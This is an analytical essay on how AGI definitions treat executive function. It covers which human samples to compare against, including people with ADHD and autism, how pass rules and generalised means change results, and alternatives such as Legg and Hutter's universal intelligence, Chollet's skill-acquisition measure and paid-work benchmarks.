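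People can have general intelligence without average or high scores on executive function tests, and a low score on one test certainly doesn't rule it out. This doesn't show that general intelligence needs no executive function, because people with ADHD or autism still have it.

People who define AGI can therefore reasonably require some capacity to keep to a goal, but they can't justify a demanding threshold by saying that intelligence requires it. They would have to base the threshold on what the machine is for, as an airline does when it requires better eyesight of pilots than of passengers. The maker of a weak system also can't excuse its scores by pointing to intelligent people who score the same. Those people have other abilities, including intact executive ones, that make up for the weakness, and the maker would have to show that the system has something equivalent.

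### Whether more control is always better

The ability to hold on to a goal can conflict with the ability to notice that the goal should change. Psychologists call this the trade-off between stability and flexibility, and the twin study of toddlers and a forbidden toy is consistent with it. Ranking people by percentile ignores this trade-off because it counts every increase in control as an improvement.

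The trade-off is like setting a threshold that new information must cross before it interrupts what someone is doing. Suppose 100 things compete for a person's attention in a day, 90 of them trivial and 10 important. With a high threshold, the person is interrupted by 9 trivial things and misses 4 important ones. Lowering the threshold raises the trivial interruptions to 36 and reduces the important misses to 1. Those 27 extra interruptions are worthwhile only if missing something important is more than nine times as bad as being interrupted for nothing. That could be true for a nurse on a ward but not for someone checking accounts.

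Better judgement would improve both results. A person who can quickly tell important interruptions from trivial ones needs little or no compromise. "More control" can therefore mean either a higher threshold for interruptions, which is sometimes harmful, or better judgement about them, which rarely is. Both raise scores on tests with a fixed goal and irrelevant distractions, like the Stroop task, so a very high score could come from either.

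Test results only partly support placing ADHD at the flexible end of this trade-off and autism at the stable end. Kofler and colleagues report that shifting is a relative weakness in autism and one of the milder problems in ADHD. But if ADHD were simply a lower threshold, people with the diagnosis should be better than average at shifting. They are slightly worse, so their difficulties are not simply a trade of stability for flexibility.

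### A foraging game

A berry-picking game provides better evidence that weak persistence can be an advantage. Animals that feed from scattered patches of food have to decide when to leave one that is running out. *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* explains the standard answer, the marginal value theorem. The forager should leave when the rate of return from the current patch falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, counting travel time.

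For example, suppose each bush yields 8 berries in the first minute, 7 in the second, 6 in the third, and so on. If the bushes are three minutes' walk apart, someone who stays five minutes at each collects 30 berries every eight minutes, or 3.75 a minute. A sixth minute would add only 3 berries, which is below that average, so it is better to move on. Staying for three minutes or seven would yield 3.5 a minute. If the bushes are only one minute apart, the best stay is three minutes, which yields 5.25 berries a minute.

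Leaving after three minutes is therefore best in one place and too early in the other. In many studies, animals stay longer than is optimal under the theorem. If people do the same, someone who tends to leave early will leave closer to the best time without calculating anything.

In *Attention deficits linked with proclivity to explore while foraging*, Barack, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) tested whether ADHD traits affect this decision, and they registered their hypothesis before the study. According to Scimex's *Could ADHD have evolved because it makes us better explorers?*, 457 people played an online game in which they could keep picking from a bush or travel to a new one. Those who screened positive for ADHD left bushes sooner and finished with more food.

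The participants reported their own symptoms, and a positive screen is not a diagnosis. The game was also short and easy, and a longer walk between bushes could have reversed the result. PsyPost's *Individuals with ADHD may be better at foraging* cautions that the result might not hold for real tasks, where exploring takes effort and has consequences. Even so, it is a clear case of people with more attention difficulties doing better at a goal that everyone shared.

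Changing conditions may also favour less consistent behaviour, because someone who always does what has worked best so far learns nothing about the alternatives. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults harvested apples for seven minutes in stable and in changing surroundings. As the title indicates, some randomness in their choices helped when the surroundings were volatile.

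These results concern when to persist, and they don't show that every executive weakness has benefits. More working memory is probably better or at worst useless, since it is hard to think of a setting where losing track of three digits helps. But the best level of persistence or resistance to distraction depends on the task, so an evaluator who always scores more of either as better will sometimes give the higher mark to the worse behaviour.

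### Deficit and difference

Clinicians mostly describe the findings as deficits. Demetriou and colleagues write of "broad executive dysfunction" in autism, and Kofler and colleagues sum up the research on both conditions by saying that the children perform "moderately worse than neurotypical children". This language has a practical purpose, because a child may get extra help at school only after a professional has documented an impairment. If the description made the difficulty sound like a mere preference, the child could lose that help.

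Many neurodivergent writers object to the standard behind the word "disorder". On the neurodiversity view, minds vary naturally, and much of what looks like a disorder is a poor fit between a person and surroundings designed for other people. A Neurodivergencia Latina writer quoted by Stimpunks prefers the name "Kinetic Cognitive Style" to ADHD and says that Kinetics "distribute their attention differently". The writer argues that calling this a disorder is "more of a value judgment than a scientific fact". The NeuroClastic writer complains that people who see an autistic person struggle in one area tend to assume weakness everywhere, while those who see a strength lose patience when the same person needs help with something else.

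The two sides can agree on nearly all the numbers. An effect size can show that one group scored lower on a test, but not whether the test should matter as much as it does or who should adapt. There is also good evidence for the NeuroClastic writer's complaint, because scores vary so much among people with either diagnosis that one weakness is a poor predictor of a person's other scores.

Some neurodiversity arguments go further than the evidence. The Neurodivergencia Latina writer suggests that Kinetics would have made excellent hunters, and *Neurodiversity at work* asks why the genes persist if neurodivergence is essentially a disability. Barack and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the traits "may serve an adaptive function in some environments". Genes can persist without any such function, for instance when each has too small an effect for natural selection to remove it. The study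 by Barack and colleagues also used an on-screen berry-picking game, which can't show how people's ancestors lived.

Changing a person's surroundings tests the disagreement better than guessing about prehistory. Wilson recommends giving autistic people more time for tasks. If someone reasons well and the extra time removes the difficulty, the problem was mostly poor fit with the surroundings. Extra time will help much less if someone forgets to begin, and no single setting explains why an adult loses track of plans at work, at home and on holiday. Both kinds of case occur in ADHD and in autism, so neither explanation is right for everyone with either diagnosis.

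## Which humans to compare with, and what counts as a pass

Anyone who sets a threshold for executive function has to decide whose scores to base it on and how much one weak score should affect the overall result. The same machine can pass or fail depending on these choices.

### Whom each target leaves out

Burnell and colleagues restrict their representative sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education because real-world situations require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully in adulthood, with the help of formal education. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a "well-educated adult", represented by a score of 100. By this they mean a highly proficient person who has mastered everything the definition tests, rather than someone with a degree.

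The DeepMind sample excludes children, as well as adults who left school early. A Kunene herder who never went to school would be excluded even if he organised his working day well. The sample does not exclude people for having ADHD or autism, and a representative sample ought to include both groups in proportion to their numbers in the population. But the education requirement probably removes many autistic people who also have an intellectual disability, and recruiters could remove others. Norman and colleagues, for example, excluded people with either diagnosis, and many test norms come from volunteers without any psychiatric condition.

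A standard based on well-educated adults may exclude nearly everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues say they test capabilities that well-educated people frequently possess, not the combined skills of all such people. However, few people may have all ten of the abilities tested, even if each is common. If 90 per cent of well-educated adults could earn full marks in any one domain, and scores in different domains were independent, about 35 per cent would earn full marks in all ten (0.9 to the power 10).

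Education doesn't guarantee an even profile either. *What Lies Behind Diagnostic Labels?* reports on university students with specific learning disorders, some of whom had gaps of up to 50 points (more than three standard deviations) between two parts of an intelligence test. These students are well educated in the ordinary sense, but some would presumably fall far short of mastery in at least one domain.

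Clinicians also choose a comparison group to suit the decision they have to make. *Regression-Based Normative Data for Independent and Cognitively Active Spanish Older Adults* suggests that norms from the general population may miss low scores in mentally active older people. A doctor looking for early decline in such a person would want norms from similar people, while someone studying the health of a whole country would not. Similarly, adults with an upper secondary education are a sensible comparison for a machine meant for office work, but a poor basis for a claim about human intelligence in general, which the herder also has.

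### How far the sample moves a percentile

Including neurodivergent people changes a system's average percentile only slightly. Suppose that 10 per cent of a representative sample have ADHD or autism and score half a standard deviation lower on average, and that a system scores at the median of the other 90 per cent. The system outscores half of the larger group and about 69 per cent of the smaller one, so including the smaller group moves it from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Even a gap of two standard deviations, the largest estimate for working memory in ADHD, would move it only to the 55th.

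Ordinary differences in recruitment can matter more. According to *The Bay Area Verbal Learning Test (BAVLT)*, 700 healthy job applicants scored about 0.4 standard deviations below the published norms on a widely used memory test. A person at the median of the published norms would therefore be at about the 66th percentile among the applicants. Either healthy sample would probably look acceptable in a report on an AI system, and readers couldn't see the 16-percentile-point difference. The paper also describes a study of patients with brain injuries in which the share of scores counted as abnormal ranged from 35 to 85 per cent, depending on the test and the norms.

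Leaving neurodivergent people out of a human sample hardly changes the median score, but it can raise the lowest score a great deal. *Advantages of the multiple case series approach* compared autistic participants with a matched group on 77 measures. On 24 of them, the autistic participants' scores spanned more than 4.8 standard deviations, which was the matched group's widest span on any measure. An evaluator who wants to say that a machine performs "below the human range" therefore has to include neurodivergent people, or the claim will be false for some people.

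### Notes, extra time and reminders

Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, response format and tools. This is harder to apply when people differ in the tools they normally use. In the Hotel Task, for example, someone with ADHD who has relied on phone alarms for years might miss the timed button presses only when they can't use their phone. If the AI system has a built-in scheduler, giving everyone a timer would make the tools equal, but the task would no longer test whether anyone can remember the button presses unaided. Taking timers away from everyone would mean disabling part of the system, although the protocol aims to test whole systems.

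Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about aids. They call it a "capability contortion" when an AI system uses a strength to cover for a weakness, such as by rereading a very long prompt because it cannot store new memories. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. By the same standard, a person who relies on alarms and standing lists is using contortions too. "Brittle" may be fair in both cases, since an alarm fails when its battery dies.

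Testing people and machines without aids gives better evidence about the ability itself, while letting each use their normal aids better predicts how they will do at work. Both comparisons are legitimate if the evaluator keeps them separate. Comparing a machine that has its usual software with people working without their usual notes serves neither purpose.

Time limits have a similar effect. Suppose a system answers 80 per cent of planning problems correctly, while people average 75 per cent in ten minutes and 85 per cent in fifteen. The system is above the human average if people get ten minutes and below it if they get fifteen. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties, but a tight limit on a planning test would make the human scores depend partly on speed. It would probably lower the scores of autistic people most, because Wilson found their largest deficit in processing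 speed. Extra time for everyone is therefore a reasonable default, except on tests meant to measure speed.

*Increased intra-individual variability among individuals with ADHD* compared each person's scores on two chapters of a university admissions test, both testing the same abilities. The sample included more than 200,000 people, more than 3,000 of whom had an ADHD diagnosis. The scores of people with ADHD differed more between chapters, whether or not they had received accommodations, even after allowing for their overall performance. A percentile from a single sitting is therefore less certain for them than for other people.

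Most published comparisons give too little information to judge any of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images and text. Of these, only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit for participants. Reporting standards now call for such details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers evaluations of chemical and biological risks, calls for the number of participants, how the researchers recruited them, the time allowed and any important differences from the AI test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also covers which humans took part and under which conditions. Neither specifically covers diagnoses or everyday aids, though an evaluator could add both in a sentence.

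### Above the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues treat the median of the human sample as an important threshold, though they don't set a single pass mark. They write that a system below the median on one or more of the ten faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in at least some real-world contexts.

They do not work out how people would do under this rule. The following figures are new and come from a simple model in which scores on each faculty follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has the same correlation. A person has a one in two chance of being above the median on each faculty, so if the ten faculties are unrelated, about 0.1 per cent of people (1 in 1,024) are above it on all ten. If every pair correlates at 0.3, the share is about 3.6 per cent. At 0.5, it is 1 in 11, or about 9.1 per cent.

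The last figure can be explained by treating each person's score on a faculty as the sum of two random numbers from the same bell curve, centred on zero. One number is the same for all ten of that person's faculties, and the other is specific to the faculty. Any two faculties then share half of their variation, so their correlation is 0.5.

The median of each score is zero. A person is above it when

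specific number > −(common number)

Reversing the sign of a number drawn from this curve gives another draw from the same curve, so each person's ten specific numbers and reversed common number are eleven independent draws. The person is above the median on every faculty only if the reversed number is the smallest of the eleven. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

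The same argument gives 1 in *n* + 1 for any number of faculties *n*, so dividing faculties more finely makes the rule stricter. If evaluators scored DeepMind's six executive abilities separately and kept the other nine faculties, only 1 person in 16 would be above the median on all 15 scores.

A system exactly at the median on every faculty beats half of the sample on each one. But it beats only 1 in 11 people on all ten, because by symmetry that is also the share who are below every median. Another 1 in 11 beat it on all ten, and the remaining 82 per cent win on some faculties and lose on others. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above every median can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each faculty taken separately, but if the system is only just above the medians, about 91 per cent of people still beat it on at least one, even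 with correlations of 0.5.

The rule is defensible as a goal for engineers. People can choose work that suits them, so a disorganised researcher can hire an assistant and avoid jobs that depend on planning. A general-purpose machine receives whatever tasks its millions of users bring, and a weakness in any faculty will affect some of those tasks. This is a good reason to want a machine to score above the median on everything, but it doesn't justify calling a below-median score a significant weakness, since at least nine people in ten would then have one.

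### Uneven scores in healthy adults

Real people are about as uneven as this model implies. Buczylowska and Petermann (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, gave six executive function tests to 444 Germans aged 18 to 99. The tests included solving mazes, putting everyday errands in order and producing words from given letters. They excluded anyone with a known neurological, psychiatric or cardiovascular condition, then calculated the gap between each person's best and worst scores, a measure Schretlen and colleagues used in 2003.

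After adjustment for age, the gap ranged from 0.47 to 5.20 standard deviations. It was more than three standard deviations in 15 per cent of people and between two and three in another 43 per cent. Only 4 per cent had a gap of one standard deviation or less. On at least one test, 53 per cent of the sample scored at least one standard deviation below average.

The average correlation between the six tests was 0.25, which under the simple model implies an average gap of about 2.2 standard deviations. The averages for the four age groups ranged from 1.8 to 2.2. Ten broad faculties, each measured with several tests, would probably correlate more strongly than six short tests, so the true share of people above every median may be closer to 9 per cent than to 3. Some of the unevenness is also measurement error, which would affect a machine's profile too.

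These results also cast doubt on the definition of a spiky profile in *Neurodiversity at work*. If a gap of two standard deviations is enough, 58 per cent of these healthy adults have spiky profiles on executive tests alone. Spiky profiles may still be more common or more extreme in autistic people, but a gap of that size does not distinguish them from anyone else.

The best-known demonstration that average people are rare comes from clothing and equipment design. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, examined ten body measurements of 4,063 members of the United States Air Force. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) recounts that none of them was average on all ten.

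Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. If "average" means the middle 30 per cent and the measurements are unrelated, the chance of being average on all ten is about 6 in a million, so we would expect 0.02 such people among 4,063. The real chance was higher because body measurements are related (tall people tend to have long arms), but it was evidently still too low to produce anyone who was average on all ten.

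Daniels's result is about being close to the middle, whereas the DeepMind rule requires scores above it. In both cases, though, a list of ten typical values need not describe any typical person. A machine that matched the human median on all ten faculties would have a flatter profile than nearly everyone in the sample.

### Lower pass marks

An evaluator could still require a system to pass on every faculty but lower the pass mark. The table uses the same model to show how many people would then pass.

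| Pass mark on all ten faculties | Unrelated faculties | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.1% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| 10th percentile | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| 5th percentile | 60% | 69% | 75% |

Even a pass mark at the 5th percentile on each test fails at least a quarter of people, a problem clinicians know well. *Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults* notes that many healthy people of all ages get at least one abnormal score when they take several tests.

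If about half of people should pass, as they would with a median cutoff on one test, the mark for each faculty should be near the 10th percentile when faculties correlate at 0.3 and near the 14th when they correlate at 0.5. A system that could not inhibit a habitual response at all would still fail, but one with the inhibition of a rather impulsive adult would usually pass.

### Averages and the means in between

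Averaging across faculties has the opposite fault. The rule is easy to interpret, since about half of people score above the average person's total, but a machine can pass with an ability missing altogether. GPT-5 averaged 57% across the ten domains of the AGI Score, with 0% for storing long-term memories and between 30% and 100% in each of the other domains. Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck in current systems.

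*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, published in October 2025, proposes a family of averages that make it harder for strengths to offset weaknesses. For *n* scores, the generalised mean is

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores get more weight. At −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The formula doesn't work at 0, so the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, replaces it there. For two scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean 30 and the harmonic mean 18.

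No value of *p* is obviously correct, so the proposal averages the results for every value from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7. The calculation starts from an arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5 instead of the published 57, but this makes little difference.

The proposal also includes a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 for memory storage. The table compares the two models under each rule. All figures except the 24 are recalculated from the published domain scores.

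| Rule | GPT-5 | Same profile with 30 for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 60 |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 24 | 54 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 49 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 30 |

The stricter rules lower the score for missing memory, and a user who had to explain the same project every morning would probably agree with that. But these rules are extremely sensitive to the difference between zero and a score just above it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 rather than 0 because it replaces each zero with one millionth of the full score. If it used 1 per cent instead, the geometric mean would be 39 and the main measure would rise from 24 to about 36. No memory test could distinguish a millionth from a hundredth, so part of the main measure comes from an arbitrary constant.

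The choice of mean also changes how much executive function counts, and it matters more than whether rule switching is worth 1 point or 5. GPT-5's zero for card sorting lowers its AGI Score by only 1 point out of 100. When *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies a weighted geometric mean within the reasoning domain, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19, mostly because of that zero.

The case for the stricter means is that abilities depend on one another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part, which fits badly with adding up points. Process overlap theory also supports this view. But people do compensate for weak executive functions to some extent, and a machine can do so by keeping files. Researchers could weaken one ability and observe how much performance on real tasks falls, to measure how much compensation a score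 should allow. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* instead compares its results with other benchmarks. GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than 57 to the 10 to 18 per cent it gets on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages from different tests can be close by accident.

Requiring an ordinary average across faculties and a low minimum on each would avoid most of these difficulties. A machine with no long-term memory or no ability to hold a goal would fail. If the average had to be above the human median and each faculty at or above the 5th percentile, a little under half of people would pass, assuming faculties correlate at 0.3 or 0.5. The rule would therefore not require a machine's abilities to be more even than people's are.

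### Whether "human level" has a fixed meaning

A more basic objection is that no pass rule can make a comparison with humans valid. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot serve as a definition, because people differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on the tasks, how to combine results or the resources allowed. He adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, since they have adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a computer. He therefore regards "human level" as a sociological comparison.

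Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, accept much of this criticism. They complain that AI researchers often compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers, and report a single human average. But they conclude that the reference should be a distribution, ideally of the world's population. "One person in a hundred can solve this" is a definite statement about humanity, even though people differ and no one person can represent them all.

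Their scales turn such statements into levels:

level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

With a base *B* of 10, a problem that 10 per cent of people can solve is at level 1, and one that 1 per cent can solve is at level 2. A system's level describes how rare its performance would be among people. The same scale works for reasoning, attention or knowledge.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues estimate how one would perform. They give a language model questions with known success rates from school assessments and reasoning tests, describe the people who took those tests, and ask what share of the world's population would succeed. The estimate should allow for age, schooling, language, health and cognitive decline. They also use a language model to rate each question's demands on 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge.

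They checked the method by having models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 when assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science assessment, the predictions correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83. The models' adjustments therefore seem to have made the predictions worse on the test that most resembles the real problem of generalising across countries. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that errors grow with cultural distance and that the scales could treat Western schooling as the norm.

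Those are problems with the estimate, and better data could fix them. The idea of a distribution answers Majumdar's first point. Once an evaluator names the population, the tasks, the conditions and the rule for combining scores, "better than 60 per cent of people" is as clear as any other measurement. Majumdar can accept this, because he proposes that claims about AGI make sense only relative to stated tasks and resources. His second point doesn't count against measuring AI against people either. Romero and colleagues compare the practice to choosing the average human foot as a unit of length, which doesn't require believing that feet are the ideal length.

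A distribution can show that a given level of inhibition is at the 20th percentile among adults with an upper secondary education, or the 30th among all adults. Somebody still has to set the pass mark by deciding whether a machine with that much inhibition is good enough, and for which work.

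## Measures of general capability that do not copy human executive function

Evaluators could avoid much of the argument over human samples by measuring something other than human mental abilities. Researchers have proposed scoring a system on the rewards it earns across all possible environments, how little experience it needs to learn new tasks, the difficulty of the tasks it can handle, or the paid work it can finish. None of these measures scores executive function separately. A system with poor control would probably score lower on all of them, but evaluators couldn't always tell why.

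### Reward across all possible environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions, such as a game, and the goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

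where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit environment about one in a million, so an agent gains more from coping with many simple environments than from mastering a few complicated ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it can only play chess.

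Executive control raises an agent's score wherever it brings more reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none, then slide down on the next turn for a larger one. All the rewards halve with each turn. Over the first two turns, resting earns 2 units and then 1, while climbing and sliding earns 0 and then 16. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, so doing well requires a little planning. In another environment, the agent earns a reward only by doing the opposite of what it did last time, so it must remember one action.

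The definition treats a person as one more agent and does not depend on how people differ. It uses no human sample or percentiles, and two people with opposite strengths could earn the same total.

But nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

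The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter think this choice matters little, because any such machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. But the extra length goes into the exponent of a task's weight. Suppose describing chess takes 30 bits on one machine and 10 on another that has the rules built in. The second machine multiplies the weight of chess by 2^20, or about a million, which makes Deep Blue look much more intelligent. Legg and Hutter say that the translation will be short for "reasonable" machines, but the formula doesn't specify which machines are reasonable, so somebody has to choose one, as with a human sample.

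The preference for simple environments is also disputed. Legg and Hutter base it on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

### Learning from little experience

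François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of training. OpenAI Five, for example, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the video game Dota 2, but within days of its public release, weaker players found ways to beat it reliably. It had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

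Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour needed in the final test differs from what worked during practice. Priors are the useful information a system starts with, and experience is the useful new information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.3 units of experience and the other needs 0.8. Dividing generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first system 0.5/0.5, or 1, and the second 0.5/1.0, or 0.5, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

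A system that quickly abandons a failed rule should need less experience, so good control raises this score too. However, Chollet's basic version assumes that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge. Such a system can't carry an old habit from one task into the next, so the score would reflect how well it handles a rule change within a task but not interference between tasks. Chollet says researchers could extend the framework to lifelong learning, which would let it measure that interference.

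He also gives a reason not to score executive tests as skills, which is that a test may require an ability in people but not in a machine. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed planning among the abilities that chess involves. People do plan when they play chess, but researchers learned little about human thought from Deep Blue's victory over the world champion in 1997.

Chollet's measure still uses people, mainly as a guide to which tasks to include. He wants tests to assume only knowledge that people may be born with, such as that objects persist and that some things act towards goals. That excludes language and even what an arrow means. This limit should reduce the advantage of schooling but may not remove it, since practice at following arbitrary rules could still help. The formula sets no human pass mark, and it averages across the things a person learns slowly and the things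 they learn quickly.

Like Legg and Hutter's, the exact formula cannot be calculated, because it relies on the same kind of complexity. Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 can only approximate it, and an approximation may reward shortcuts. Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models a simpler set of ARC puzzles and asked for the rule behind each answer. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that when the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. The models may not have used the rules they stated, but the result is some evidence that they solved some of the puzzles in unintended ways.

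Learning speed may also be only part of what people mean by intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts it as one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

### Matching abilities to demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) begins by rating each task on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it.

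The scales include attention and three parts of metacognition, but not planning, inhibition, shifting or working memory. Zhou and colleagues think working memory is a useful concept for people but not a very insightful one for AI.

The scale for learning and abstraction includes something close to shifting. In one level 4 example, the solver must judge which arrangements of coloured shapes are valid while the rule keeps changing. At first, red must never touch blue. Later, triangles must point toward squares, and finally red triangles must point toward blue squares. As in card sorting, the solver has to notice that the old rule no longer applies.

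Suppose this task also demands level 3 attention and no knowledge of natural science. The table gives two imaginary systems.

| | Learning | Attention | Natural science | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand of the task | 4 | 3 | 0 | |
| System A | 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| System B | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

A has the higher average, but it will probably fail because its attention falls short of the demand and its scientific knowledge doesn't help. B will probably succeed because it meets every demand.

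An ability of 4.6 means that a system succeeds half the time on tasks that demand level 4.6 on that scale and no higher level on any other. An ability score therefore changes less than an average score when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, answered 62 per cent of one set of science questions correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. If an evaluator repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3.

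Rating tasks by hand would take too long, so the researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on the team. The researchers then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success about 84 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The figure was 81 per cent for types of task new to the method and 75 per cent for new benchmarks.

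This is better evidence of usefulness than Hou and colleagues found for psychologists' labels. But good predictions from all the ratings together don't show that each scale measures what its name suggests.

The levels reflect differences between people because they depend on how few people could do a task, much as on the scales of Romero and colleagues. Here, roughly one person in ten should be able to solve a level 2 task and one in a hundred a level 3 task. Not all the examples fit, since one level 2 attention task is to find all the vowels in a nine-word sentence, which nearly any literate adult can do. An uneven profile matters only when a task demands more of an ability than the person or system has.

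The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, accepts that the first version predates much stronger models and agents. The questions in that version are text with checkable answers, and few involve acting over many steps. On a long task, losing track of the goal and accumulating small errors would probably both look like difficulty with length. The same problem affects the time horizon measure from the research organisation METR, which rates tasks by how long they take people.

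But the method is a good way to decide whether executive functions belong among the scales. Researchers could add a scale for planning or for dropping outdated rules, and check whether it improves predictions on held-out tasks. If it did, that would justify including it without relying on human factor analysis.

### Paid work

The most direct approach is to give systems work and see whether they finish it. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks "for which humans get paid". OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI by economically valuable work.

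*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a test of this kind. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures the share in which their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

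Astra's score is surprisingly low for a model that was nearly perfect on ARC-AGI-3. Being able to find a goal and plan towards it in an unfamiliar game is evidently not enough to complete most of these projects. But the index doesn't show why a project failed. The agent could have forgotten part of the brief, or followed all of it and produced an ugly drawing.

The comparison doesn't take into account how the freelancer's mind works. Someone with ADHD who relies on alarms and delivers good work sets the same standard as someone who needs no reminders. But the standard is a specialist's, and a typical adult would presumably fail most of the projects, because few people have the skills for more than one or two trades. A score of 41.3 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a system has 41.3 per cent of an ordinary person's abilities.

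### Whether human intelligence is too specialised to copy

Majumdar's point that people aren't general in any formal sense can support a more radical criticism, that people are a bad model for general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) makes this criticism and adds that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are missing. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only compared with other people, since computers easily beat him.

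Chollet gives examples of the limits of human planning and working memory. People struggle to plan more than a few years ahead, and large-scale arithmetic overloads their working memory. They are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked to find the longest route. A human percentile for planning or working memory may therefore be an undemanding target.

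Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time and memory are always limited, so people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

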